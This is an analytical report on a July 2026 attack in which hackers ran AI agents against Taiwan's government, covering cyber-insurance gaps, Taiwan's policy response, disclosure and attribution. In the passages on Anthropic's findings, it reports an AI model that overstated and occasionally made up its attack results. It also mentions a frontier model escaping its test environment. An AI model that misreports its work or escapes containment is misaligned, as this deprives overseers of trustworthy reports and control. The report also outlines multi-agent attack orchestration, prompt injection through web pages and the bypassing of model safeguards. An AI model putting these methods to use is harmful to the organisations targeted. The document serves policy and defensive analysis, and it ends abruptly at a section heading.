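# Policy and cyber-insurance reactions to the July 2026 AI-agent attack on Taiwan's government

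## The July 2026 attack and the first insurance report

In early July 2026 hackers used a group of AI agents to break into Taiwanese government computer systems. The case became public on 12 August, when Dream, an Israeli company that sells cyber defence to governments, published its research on the intrusion without naming the victim, and the Financial Times reported that it was Taiwan. A day later Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, but did not disclose where the hackers came from, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Matthew Sellers had already argued on 12 August, in *Autonomous AI hit on Taiwan linked to China* in the trade publication Insurance Business, that US cyber-insurance policies may not be ready for an attack run largely by an AI system.

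An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal that someone gives it. It can run software, read the result and pick the next step, repeating this for hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Several agents can divide a job among them. The operator is the person or group that sets up the agent, picks the target and sets the goal. Attribution is the finding that a particular person, group or state was behind an attack. Security researchers can reach this finding from technical traces, a government can announce it as a political act, and a court can make it under legal rules of evidence, but their findings may differ.

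A cyber policy is an insurance contract that pays for losses from events such as data theft, system outage and extortion. The insurer owes nothing until an event meets the policy's own definition, known as the coverage trigger. Even then, the insurer can rely on an exclusion, a clause that removes losses the policy would otherwise cover. The war exclusion removes losses from war and, in newer wordings, from some or all cyberattacks that a state carries out or backs. AI agents complicate both the trigger and the war exclusion. The drafters may have had a human hacker in mind when they wrote the trigger, and a war exclusion is of little use to an insurer until somebody can say which state, if any, backed the operator.

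### Dream's account of the four days

Dream reconstructed the attack afterwards from the attackers' own records. Its researchers came across an online archive of 1,395 files, totaling 160 megabytes, during general work on hacking groups, according to InternetUA's *Китайські хакери здійснили безпрецедентну кібератаку на Тайвань за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story. The files dated from the operation.

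The hackers built their system from public AI models and two open-source frameworks for running AI agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the system launched 12 waves of attack over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at the same time. It compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records and set up lasting access to a government web application. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) adds that the agents mapped 21 government systems. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in Reuters' *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the personnel records came from the justice ministry.

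Each agent had its own target or line of attack. When one route closed, the system searched published security research for others, scored the possible routes by their chance of success and switched to the best. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed. The weaknesses were of familiar kinds, and Lagonsin reports no use of previously undisclosed software flaws.

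The numbers are open to question because they come from one company's reading of one archive. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters, and the security company Tenable notes in its blog post *The Agentic AI threat cluster* that nobody else has published an analysis of the archive. Dream also has a commercial interest in the subject because it serves governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and it raised $260 million in June 2026. The ministry's statement corroborates the month, the government targets and the overseas hackers, and it mentions OpenClaw by name. But as Reuters and CNN report it, the statement contains no count of systems, accounts or records. Tenable nevertheless writes as if the ministry had confirmed Dream's figures.

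Dream's larger claim is that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed". Its chief business and strategy officer, Amir Becker, said that such an operation used to need a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. Neither statement includes a figure. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* also quotes a qualification from Dream's post, that a system performing at this level "takes more work than 'just' running a model", since somebody has to adapt it to the task and tune how the agents coordinate. Both claims can be true, because the main expense may be building the system once, after which the operator can presumably point it at another target for much less. If so, insurers should worry more about how often such attacks happen than about how sophisticated any one of them is.

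### Where the accounts differ

Dream never named Taiwan. According to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the Financial Times learned the country's name from a person familiar with the matter, while Dream cited company policy and said only that it had informed one country in the Asia-Pacific region. InternetUA reports that the ministry at first declined to comment, citing confidentiality. The ministry's 13 August statement leaves little doubt that Taiwan was the victim.

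Dream did not link the campaign to any state or known group, although the language of the files led many analysts to suspect a Chinese operator. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* describes the incident as a nation-state attack but reports two sentences later that Taiwan had not confirmed which country was responsible.

Tenable dates the hackers' activity to 1 to 4 July. The ministry told the public that its monitoring units detected an "abnormal attack" in July, without giving the day, and that its National Institute of Cyber Security issued a series of alerts beginning on 20 July. If Tenable's dates are right, the first alert came sixteen days after the campaign ended. It is unclear who noticed the attack first. The ministry credited its own units, but Dream says that it notified the affected bodies through national computer emergency response channels,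 and Lagonsin gives no date for that notice.

Several reports also place the hackers inside more organisations than Dream's evidence supports. Sellers wrote that the operation "expanded into Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies", and Lagonsin wrote that it moved into them. Dream's post says the operation expanded to these bodies, as well as to government suppliers and a government email system, but the same sentence, which CyberScoop quotes, explains that the agents were scanning them for weaknesses. Blanchard and Satter likewise say only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency. Scanning a system means probing it for a way in, and none of these reports mentions an account or a record taken from the agency or the energy companies.

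That difference would matter to an insurer, because a company that hackers entered may have to pay for investigation, notification and repair, while one they only scanned may have nothing to claim for. Of all the targets, the energy companies and the suppliers are probably the most likely to hold commercial cyber policies.

### How autonomous the attack was

CNN reported that experts believe this to be the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, and cited Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, saying much the same. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) also uses "fully autonomous" in its title. Dream's post more cautiously called the case a "near-autonomous attack", but Becker told the Financial Times it was the first attack on a government Becker had seen that was autonomous from beginning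 to end.

The ministry said hackers had taken "a hybrid approach", combining conventional operations with AI agents such as OpenClaw. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters, "There's still a human in there somewhere." Somebody had to choose whom to attack, set an objective and give the order. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that people selected the targets, defined the objectives, assembled the framework and got past the underlying model's safeguards, and that the AI then had considerable freedom within the mission. Even the SecureWorld article quotes a security executive, Diana Kelley of Noma Security, as saying that humans appear to have selected the initial targets and objectives.

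Much of this dispute is over the word "autonomous." The detailed accounts broadly agree that people set the goal and built the system, and that the agents then chose most of the individual steps. "Fully autonomous" reasonably describes how the steps were carried out, but it is misleading when applied to the whole campaign.

It is unclear what "hybrid" means here. It could mean only that people prepared the system and set it running, or that hackers were breaking into systems by hand during the same days. Reuters renders the ministry's words as "manual operations", which suggests the second reading, while Dream holds that the agents changed tactics and checked their findings without human direction at each step. Neither Blanchard and Satter nor CNN quotes the ministry on which operations were manual, and Dream's archive records the agents' work, so it might not show what a person did elsewhere.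 On either reading, the system had a human operator, whom nobody has identified, and did not attack a government on its own initiative.

### The argument in Insurance Business

Sellers wrote the article before the ministry's statement, using Dream's findings and the Financial Times story. Sellers sees two gaps in US cyber policies.

One problem is establishing who directed the attack. Insurers increasingly exclude war and state activity, but they can apply such an exclusion only if someone can say with confidence who was responsible. In the Taiwan case, there was strong suspicion but no formal attribution. Sellers compares this with a dispute over attacks on US water utilities, in which a lawyer observed that coverage can depend on whether investigators trace an incident to a state-backed group, and that incomplete evidence can leave this unresolved for months. Until then, neither the policyholder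 nor the insurer knows whether the exclusion applies. The article adds that analysts at the investment firm Conning doubt whether private insurers can absorb the largest state-driven losses alone, and that this points towards a backstop, in which the government promises to pay part of insured losses above a set size.

The other gap is in how cyber policies define an attacker. Some define a "hacker" as a person, and Tim Johnson, head of insurance at the British law firm Browne Jacobson, has pointed out that this leaves unclear whether they cover an attack by an autonomous AI. Sellers thinks the ambiguity could help or hurt a policyholder, depending on how a court reads the wording.

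The cyber-insurance market had changed little by August. Christopher Keegan of the broker Brown & Brown Risk Solutions described it as competitive, profitable and not yet repriced for this risk. Caspar Rogers, a broker at Assured, expected insurers to revisit clauses that limit what they owe when a single AI-enabled event hits many policyholders.

This is fairly thin evidence about US policies. Sellers quotes no policy wording and reports no claim arising from the attack. The lawyers and brokers in the article discuss AI-driven or state-linked attacks in general, and none of their reported remarks is about Taiwan. The second gap depends on a point made by a lawyer at a British firm, though the article is about the American market. Sellers raises two good questions but does not prove that an American insurer would refuse to pay.

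The ministry's statement, a day later, named no state, so it did not resolve the problem of attribution. It did make the problem of the non-human hacker look smaller, at least in this case, because if people combined manual operations with AI agents, a policyholder can more easily show that a person was behind the intrusion.

### Counting the earlier cases

Sellers calls Taiwan the third publicly disclosed incident, within about a year, of an AI system running an attack with minimal human involvement, but by the article's own list it is the fourth. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, disclosed that somebody had used Claude to automate data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 it disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations, with the AI doing an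 estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In late July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking individual who had connected the DeepSeek model to Hermes, one of the two frameworks used in the Taiwan attack.

Of these cases, the 2025 espionage campaign fits the description best. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a system that ran operations "without direct human involvement in tactical execution", although CyberScoop reports that researchers found significant human work behind that campaign too.

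The July 2026 case fits badly, and Sellers misreports it. According to the article, the individual used the agent to attack more than 460 systems and breached 14. According to Unit 42, the 460 includes both autonomous and manual attempts, and the individual achieved all 14 confirmed successes manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The agent found targets, researched their weaknesses and tried to break in without further instructions, but it compromised none of them. Unit 42 considers that it failed narrowly, because particular settings on the targets stopped it and weaker ones would not have. If the case is excluded because the agent breached nothing, Taiwan becomes the third after all, though for a reason that Sellers does not give.

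The list also leaves out an attack on a government. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a group that compromised six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent took part from the first entry through to the theft of data, but the hackers used it mainly as an assistant, watching what it did and interrupting and correcting it when it went off course. Under the standard of "minimal human involvement", Sellers could properly omit this case, but a looser standard would include both it and a second campaign, against financial organisations in Brazil, that Trend Micro found in April 2026.

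Hackers had used an AI agent inside Mexican government systems six months before the Taiwan attack, so Taiwan was a first only among attacks in which the agents mostly ran themselves. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that Taiwan was "not the first AI-driven government attack", only the first that people had heard about. The Mexican intrusions support at least the first part of his statement.

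Tenable counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but it uses different criteria. Its total includes a frontier AI model that escaped from its test environment during legitimate safety testing, with no attacker involved. It also includes an extortion campaign against databases by an actor known as JADEPUFFER. Sellers's list omits this campaign, though it may well belong there.

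Whether Taiwan comes third, fourth or later therefore depends on how much human supervision a case may involve and whether a failed attack counts. Sellers tells underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer takes and at what price, that they now have three documented examples of an autonomous or near-autonomous intrusion from start to finish. The Unit 42 case cannot be one of them, because the autonomous part of that attack failed to gain access. For the others, Sellers counts organisations, accounts and records but does not give the financial losses, which an underwriter would need to set a premium.

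## What governments did, and the questions for national cyber policy

Taiwan's government handled the July attack largely out of public view, and says it finished investigating before it told the public anything. It relied mostly on existing laws and programmes, and some of its earlier warnings had covered the software that the hackers used. No other government appears to have reacted publicly to the attack.

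### Taiwan's response, from July to November

Two bodies under the Ministry of Digital Affairs handle most government cyber security. The Administration for Cyber Security writes and enforces the rules, and the National Institute of Cyber Security does technical work such as tests, site visits and alerts.

*境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports the ministry's 13 August statement almost in full. According to the statement, the ministry began an investigation after monitoring units found the attack, while the institute sent out alerts, starting on 20 July. By 13 August the ministry had finished investigating the attack's source, methods and extent, and the affected bodies had dealt with it one after another.

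The ministry also said that the hackers' agents could chain several techniques together quickly and that they used secondary systems, such as backup and test machines, as stepping stones. This made the attack fast, cheap and large. The ministry said the government had since issued protective guidelines, stepped up monitoring at each agency and strengthened the sharing of threat information between agencies. The government would also keep watching for other attack routes, which suggests that officials were not certain they had found every way in.

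The statement did not name a country, give any numbers, identify the agencies the hackers hit, or make clear whether any data had left the government's systems. The ministry probably knew which agencies were hit and had the numbers, since it said it had fully investigated the extent of the attack. It may not have known the country, because the "source" of an attack may mean only the computers that sent the traffic. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' annual threat survey, *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), about 60 per cent of the addresses behind attacks on government networks in 2025 were abroad, and 52 per cent of the foreign ones were in the United States. The ministry calls these addresses springboards, because hackers route their attacks through other people's machines.

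The ministry gave more detail in a less noticed document, its monthly cyber security bulletin (*資通安全網路月報*) for July 2026. It wrote that hackers had used open-source AI agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent against government websites that month. They broke into a cloud service, and data leaked. They also exploited existing flaws in individual websites, including SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form), path traversal (asking a server for files outside the folder it is meant to share) and unrestricted file downloads.

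The bulletin entry is the best official support so far for Dream's account. The August statement named only OpenClaw, while the bulletin names both frameworks Dream found and reports a leak. But the entry is a single sentence that doesn't give the number of records or name an agency, and it may cover more than one group of hackers.

Other official records from those weeks do not mention the attack. The minutes of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' department heads for 16 July, *第26次主管會議紀錄* (2026), and 18 August, *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), have no entry on it, even though the ministry had issued its statement five days before the August meeting. The ministry removes the discussion items and the minister's instructions from the public versions, so officials may well have talked about it. The August minutes also list a 9 July meeting of Taiwan's national cyber security taskforce, which discussed, among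 other things, how to respond to threats from frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. That meeting took place eleven days before the first alert and, by Tenable's dates, five days after the campaign ended, but nothing on record connects it with the intrusion.

According to the July minutes, the institute had by then visited five bodies, including the Ministry of Justice, to check how resilient their systems were. The hackers took personnel records from that ministry, according to Dream. The minutes do not give the date of the visit. If it came before the attack, it did not prevent the theft, but the ministry might not have received any written advice by then, because the institute has up to two months after a visit to deliver it.

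### The policies already in place

The broadest of the older policies is the seventh phase of the National Cyber Security Development Program, which runs from 2025 to 2028. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (July 2025)* lists its goals as strengthening defences across society, building up the domestic security industry and developing new defensive technology. One of the program's four strategies for this phase is about AI.

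On 29 August 2025 the legislature passed an amendment to the Cyber Security Management Act, which sets security duties for government agencies and some other bodies, including critical infrastructure providers. According to the ministry's August 2025 bulletin, the Administration for Cyber Security planned to revise eight sets of subordinate rules within six months of promulgation, so they would take effect with the Act. The amended law requires a ban on products that endanger national cyber security, tightens supply-chain checks and widens third-party audits, according to the annual survey.

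These duties mostly concern what agencies buy and whom they hire, so they bear on only part of the July attack. A ban on dangerous products, for example, does not fix an old flaw in an agency's own website. Dream found that the agents had also turned to the government's IT suppliers. The Administration for Cyber Security had already begun joint audits of 15 major IT service companies on 21 May 2026, on behalf of 121 agencies, and auditors had visited nine of the companies by the end of July.

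Taiwanese officials had also studied OpenClaw. In a press release of 25 March, the Administration for Cyber Security's *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026), they warned that the tool has extensive privileges on a user's machine and can run around the clock, so a badly protected copy could let hackers into a company's network. A web page might contain hidden instructions that the agent then obeys, and an add-on might carry malicious code. During long runs an agent also compresses its earlier notes to save space, and may lose the safety rules its user gave it. The officials advised users to:

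- run the agent on a separate machine
- give it its own accounts with minimal permissions
- require a person to approve risky actions
- inspect every add-on
- write the safety rules into the agent's long-term memory file.

By June the institute had tested OpenClaw and a similar tool, NemoClaw. It found that NemoClaw's isolation feature blocked some attacks but that neither tool could effectively prevent the loss of safety rules, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第25次主管會議紀錄* (2026).

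All of this advice was for people who install an agent and might lose control of it. In July the hackers set up the agents themselves and wanted them to break in, so none of the five measures could have stopped them. The ministry's annual survey, published in March, does describe hackers using HexStrike-AI, an automated testing platform, to write attack code for newly disclosed flaws and to retry when an attempt failed. The ministry says this cut the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation from days or weeks to minutes. But the OpenClaw warning does not discuss hackers using OpenClaw this way.

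On 4 November the minister, Lin Yi-jing, presented three strategies at a conference in Taipei: using AI to strengthen defence, protecting the whole semiconductor supply chain, and cutting unnecessary network connections so that hackers have fewer ways in. The third fits the ministry's finding about backup and test systems. But the strategies look more like general policy than lessons from the July attack, because the report of the speech, *數發部：台灣政府網路每日平均遭受約280萬次入侵嘗試* (謝, 2026), does not mention the attack, and no chipmaker is among the known targets.

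| Date | Official step | Connection with the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Seventh national programme begins | Earlier |
| 29 August 2025 | Legislature amends the Cyber Security Management Act | Earlier |
| 25 March 2026 | Warning to users of OpenClaw | Earlier |
| June 2026 | Minutes report the OpenClaw and NemoClaw tests | Earlier |
| 9 July 2026 | Taskforce discusses frontier AI models | Later than the campaign, no recorded link |
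| 20 July 2026 | First alert | Direct response |
| 31 July 2026 | Incident-response guide for companies | Later, no recorded link |
| 13 August 2026 | Ministry's public statement | Direct response |
| After July 2026 | July bulletin | Mentions attacks with OpenClaw and Hermes Agent |
| 4 November 2026 | Lin's three strategies | Later, no recorded link |

The 31 July guide is for company staff without technical training. It covers six common situations, including ransomware and stolen accounts, but not attacks by AI agents.

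### What the daily attack counts measure

Lin told the November conference that Taiwan's government networks face about 2.8 million intrusion attempts a day. As 謝 reports it, this number includes attempts from any country. Coverage of the July attack often includes a similar number from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, 2.63 million a day in 2025. The Bureau counted Chinese attacks on key infrastructure, from hospitals to banks, as Blanchard and Satter report, and found them 6 per cent more frequent than in 2024. Because the two numbers count different things, the gap of about 6 per cent between them does not show a further rise within a year. CNN and Sellers both shorten the Bureau's number to Chinese attacks on Taiwan, which leaves out the limit to key infrastructure.

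Both numbers are counts of attempts, not successful break-ins. Most attempts are presumably automated probes that a filter blocks, and the total depends heavily on where the filter is placed and what it counts as one attempt. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' IT department, which protects only that ministry, reported blocking more than 7 million attacks in one month.

Incident reports from agencies are closer to a count of real harm, but they unexpectedly fell, from 235 in July 2025 to 145 in July 2026, and 62 of the 145 came from security exercises. The number of pieces of threat intelligence the government collected also fell by 16,464 from June, to 73,650. Judged by these totals, July 2026 was a quiet month for Taiwan. Insurers should be wary of them too, because a campaign that compromises 85 accounts may add only a few reports.

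### Foreign governments and the Five Eyes warning

Neither Blanchard and Satter nor CNN quotes an official from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan or the European Union on the attack, and none of these governments is known to have made a statement about it. That is weak evidence of indifference, since governments often share such information privately. Officials and experts from several of them attended the November conference, but Taiwan has held it since 2023, so their attendance was hardly a reaction to the July attack. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined talks on critical infrastructure, and participants from Britain, Estonia and the EU joined sessions on supply chains.

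Taiwan also continued its ordinary diplomacy on AI during the investigation. From 23 to 25 July, a deputy minister led a delegation to a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital and AI ministers in Chengdu, China, where the participating economies issued a joint statement on promoting AI development in the region. The ministry's August minutes do not record whether anyone at the meeting raised the attack.

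Sellers writes that Five Eyes intelligence agencies have warned that AI-driven attacks "of this scale could become common within months". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The warning, their cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is dated 22 June, about nine days before the hackers' first known activity in Taiwan. It is the only foreign warning Sellers cites, and it is not about the Taiwan case. The heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain signed it, as did the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the cyber security director of the US National Security Agency.

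The six wrote that frontier AI models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They did not mention AI agents, or predict the scale of any attack or how common such attacks would become. Sellers's version is a fairly generous inference from the text.

Other readers have also departed from the warning's wording. The Insurance Business headline *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* places the threat in the future, but the signatories wrote that adversaries are already using AI to move faster. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expect the hacking abilities of the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, to become broadly available within the year, despite the developers' efforts to restrict them. That is plausible but more specific than the published text. Olivia Shen of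 the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Australia stays closer to the text, interpreting the message as a matter of when breaches occur, not if.

The agencies addressed the warning to business leaders and asked them to expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, control who has access, and rehearse for incidents. The agencies conceded that none of this advice was new. They proposed no rules for AI developers and did not mention insurance.

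The attack on Taiwan that followed differed somewhat from the danger they had described. The hackers used publicly available models and free frameworks, so they apparently did not need anything that a developer was withholding.

### Whether any government is ready

Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center told CNN that the July attack raised the question of whether the world had the laws, technical capabilities and policies to defend itself against AI. Huang saw "significant gaps" and thought every country, not just Taiwan, was still unprepared.

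No government seems to have answered Huang directly. Lin has sounded more confident than Huang. In June, about two weeks before the attack, the ministry's minutes recorded praise that the Administration for Cyber Security had "defended well". In November, Lin offered Taiwan's democratic partners the benefit of its long experience of attacks. The Five Eyes agencies are closer to Huang's view, since they told leaders to assume that breaches will occur.

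For Taiwan, at least, official evidence supports Huang. In a 2025 exercise, friendly hackers tested 3,823 internet-facing systems at 71 agencies and found 441 weaknesses, 20 of them critical, at 39 of the agencies. CNN quotes no comparable evidence from Huang about other countries, so the claim about "every country" is probably best read as an experienced person's judgement.

### How soon a victim government should disclose

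Taiwan told the public about the attack 24 days after the first alert and, by Tenable's dates, 40 days after the campaign ended. As Focus Taiwan notes, the ministry's statement followed the Financial Times story, and it is unclear whether the ministry would otherwise have said anything. The statement gave no reason for the delay, and neither Blanchard and Satter nor CNN quotes anyone who criticised or defended it, so the arguments on each side have to come from the facts of the case.

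Governments have good reasons to wait before announcing an intrusion. If the hackers still have access, an announcement may prompt them to hide, or to take what they can before they lose it. Dream found that the hackers had set up lasting access to a government web application, and the ministry was still watching for other routes in August. An early statement might also have misstated the extent of the attack.

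But other people needed the information. Other governments might have been next, and any defender could have used the finding about backup and test machines. Agencies rely heavily on outside help to notice intrusions, since almost 73 per cent of the incident reports they filed in 2025 followed an alert sent to them. The energy companies and suppliers that the agents scanned may be no better at noticing, and the ministry did not make clear whether its July alerts reached them. Nor did it make clear whether anyone had told the officials whose personnel records the hackers took, who need to know so that they can guard against fraud or blackmail.

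A government can reduce the conflict between these aims by telling different people at different times. It can alert defenders at once without naming the victim, notify the people whose data leaked as soon as it knows who they are, and publish a full account after it has closed the routes the attackers used. Taiwan did alert defenders before it told the public, although the first alert came late if Tenable's dates are right. The 24 days of public silence are easier to defend than the statement that ended them. By then Dream had described the techniques, yet the ministry published fewer facts about the damage than it put in its monthly bulletin.

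### What rules for AI developers can achieve

A framework such as OpenClaw or Hermes gives an AI model tools and keeps it working towards its goal. Anyone can copy, alter and run an open-source framework without permission, so rules on its developers do little to stop a hacker who already has a copy. Rules on the model's developer can do more if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic could report the two campaigns of 2025 because the hackers used Claude and the company could see what they did with it. A developer cannot see how its model is used when others download it and run it themselves.

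Governments can also restrict access to the strongest models. Insurance Business reports that the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models about a week before the Five Eyes warning. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Such limits may give defenders some time, but by CyberScoop's reading, the Five Eyes agencies expect similar abilities to spread within the year. Limits on the newest models also would not have stopped hackers who could manage with public ones.

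Chinese regulators and state institutions tightened their controls on OpenClaw in March 2026 because such tools can gain unusually broad access to a user's devices and data, according to The Star's *HKGAI to launch world’s first governed AI agent network amid OpenClaw frenzy*. Taiwan's officials had much the same worry that month. Such controls can protect a bank or a ministry that obeys them, but they are unlikely to deter somebody who installs the software to break into a foreign government. If the operator of the July attack was in China, which nobody has established, China's controls did not prevent it.

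At about the same time, a government-backed research centre in Hong Kong proposed a more ambitious measure, an open-source network called ClawNet that would give each agent an identity, fixed limits and a traceable record of what it did. Zhang Yonggang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued that without an identity nobody can define what an agent has authority to do. The network might help a company tell its own agents from an intruder's, although a hacker would not register.

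Taiwan also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026. On 7 July the ministry asked other regulators to apply a draft framework for classifying AI risks under the Act. Like the Chinese controls, it can guide organisations within the country, but it has no practical force over a hacker abroad who runs a modified copy of free software.

The Five Eyes agencies want the makers of the software that gets attacked to carry more of the burden, by making products that are secure by design and by default. This has an advantage over rules for AI developers, because a website without a flaw is protected against every agent, whoever built it and wherever it runs. But it will take time, because government agencies will keep using older products for years.

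### Whether defenders can respond at the speed of agents

Dream holds that attacking has become cheaper but defending has not, and officials have reached a similar conclusion. The Five Eyes agencies want defenders to adopt AI because attackers already have, and Lin lists AI-assisted defence among Taiwan's strategies. The problem may soon grow. Sellers reports that OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference in early August expected criminal groups to build their own networks of coordinated agents.

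By Tenable's dates, Taiwan's first alert came far too late to match the speed of agents, but for much of this attack, fixing well-known flaws may matter more than reacting faster. SQL injection and path traversal are old techniques that programmers have long known how to prevent. The ministry's July bulletin describes another case, which it does not link to AI agents. A government website put the verification code for a password reset in the page's source code, where an attacker could read it. Faster monitoring would do little about such a flaw. The Five Eyes agencies similarly write that success will come from "getting the basics right" and not from having the most tools.

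But the basics are harder to get right when agents are looking for mistakes. A human team with limited time might never try a forgotten test server, but a system with eight agents working in parallel can try everything it finds. Small flaws that were once fairly safe to leave for next year are now more dangerous, even if the techniques for exploiting them have not changed.

AI can help defenders look for those flaws first, at their own pace. On 1 July Taiwan opened registration for its second national bug hunt, in which friendly hackers may use AI tools to search for flaws in important government software and security products. Only five vendors had signed up by the end of the month. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write, test and install the fix, and the Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles as a risk.

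Speed matters most once hackers are inside. Christopher Keegan, an insurance broker quoted by Sellers, warned that AI is unusually effective at moving from an initial foothold towards an organisation's most sensitive systems. An employee who has to read an alert, call a colleague and agree to disconnect a server will often be too slow. Software that automatically suspends accounts or isolates machines could keep up, but a false alarm could then shut down a hospital's records or a tax office. The Five Eyes agencies ask for fast containment but do not specify how much of it to automate, and the published accounts of Taiwan's strategies do not settle this either.

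## How a cyberattack is attributed to a state

No government is known to have accused a state of the July attack on Taiwan, although several headlines linked the hackers to China. To hold China responsible under international law, an accuser would have to identify who ran the attack, link them to the Chinese state and show that the link meets a legal test.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. In technical attribution, investigators use forensic tools to work out where an operation came from, how it worked and, if they can, who ran it. In political attribution, a government publicly declares who was responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats what particular people did as the conduct of a state.

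A government may know who carried out an attack but keep quiet for diplomatic reasons, or it may accuse a state without showing that the facts satisfy the legal rules for attribution. The difference matters most when the victim wants to retaliate. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. International law allows them only against a state that is legally responsible for a wrong, so a public accusation is not enough to justify them. Insurance contracts can set their own tests for attribution, which may be less strict.

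### What links the July attack to China

The main public evidence is language. According to Security Affairs, internal communications tied to the hacking tool were in simplified Chinese, while the stolen data was in traditional Chinese. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that simplified characters typically indicate speakers from mainland China. The traditional characters help identify the victim, not the hackers, because governments in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use them.

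Simplified Chinese characters are weak evidence of a link to China. Singapore uses them too, and a hacker could write in them to mislead investigators. AI models can also produce fluent Chinese for an operator who does not speak it. Instructions that a person typed would be better evidence than notes the agents wrote for each other, but "internal communications" could mean either.

Even proof that the operator lived in mainland China would not show that the Chinese state was involved. In late July, Unit 42 described another case involving a Chinese speaker and the Hermes framework, and that case concerned one individual. The choice of targets is more suggestive of state involvement, because a justice ministry's personnel records would interest an intelligence service. Blanchard and Satter also report that Taiwan has complained for years of Chinese cyberattacks as part of what it calls hybrid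 warfare. But a criminal could sell the same records, possibly to a government.

According to SecureWorld, neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government has confirmed where the hackers came from. China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with the island, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the attack.

### What AI agents change for investigators

Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as reusing its own code, renting servers from the same companies, or working office hours in one time zone. AI agents weaken several of these clues. Anyone can download OpenClaw and Hermes, so finding them hardly narrows the list of suspects. Code written by a model carries fewer traces of a human programmer's style. Agents can also work through the night, so the hours of activity are weaker evidence of the attackers' time zone.

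Anthropic found that the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for security testing and put their own development work into connecting these tools to Claude. Experts at a November 2025 workshop said that generative AI can rewrite an attack tool's code to get past defences, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Such rewriting would presumably also make it harder to link two attacks by the same group.

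On the other hand, agents keep records, because they would lose track of a job that lasts for days if they didn't store their goals and findings. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote structured files on the services it found, the passwords it collected and the progress of each attack, which let one operator hand work over to another. Dream's archive seems to be a similar record. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Dream could tell from it how the system gave agents different tasks and routes. Few human teams would write down so much. If such files include the operator's own instructions, they may be the best evidence of what the operator wanted, and perhaps of who was paying.

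The records need checking, though. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. An agent's log is therefore better evidence of what somebody asked the agent to do than of what it achieved. The cross-checking between agents in the Taiwan attack should have removed some errors. Checking the records against the government's own system logs would be a stronger test, but Taiwan has not published those logs. A court would also ask who could have altered the archive before Dream copied it, and outsiders cannot investigate this without the files.

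Anthropic also had the hackers' account activity, which Dream lacked. It detected the hackers in mid-September and mapped the operation over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them and informing the authorities and affected organisations. It could see that requests arrived at several per second, too fast for a person, and it could see when people stepped in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

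Much less evidence has been published for Chinese state involvement. Anthropic announced "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but the full report gives no evidence for this beyond calling the group well resourced and professionally coordinated. The company may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, such as to avoid showing other groups what to hide. It could also see only what the hackers did with Claude. Just Security reports that some outside researchers have questioned how effective the campaign was, but that is a separate question from who ran it.

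If the hackers used a model running on its developer's servers, that developer might have similar account records for the July attack, but no developer is known to have published anything about the attack.

### The US accusation against QTFY

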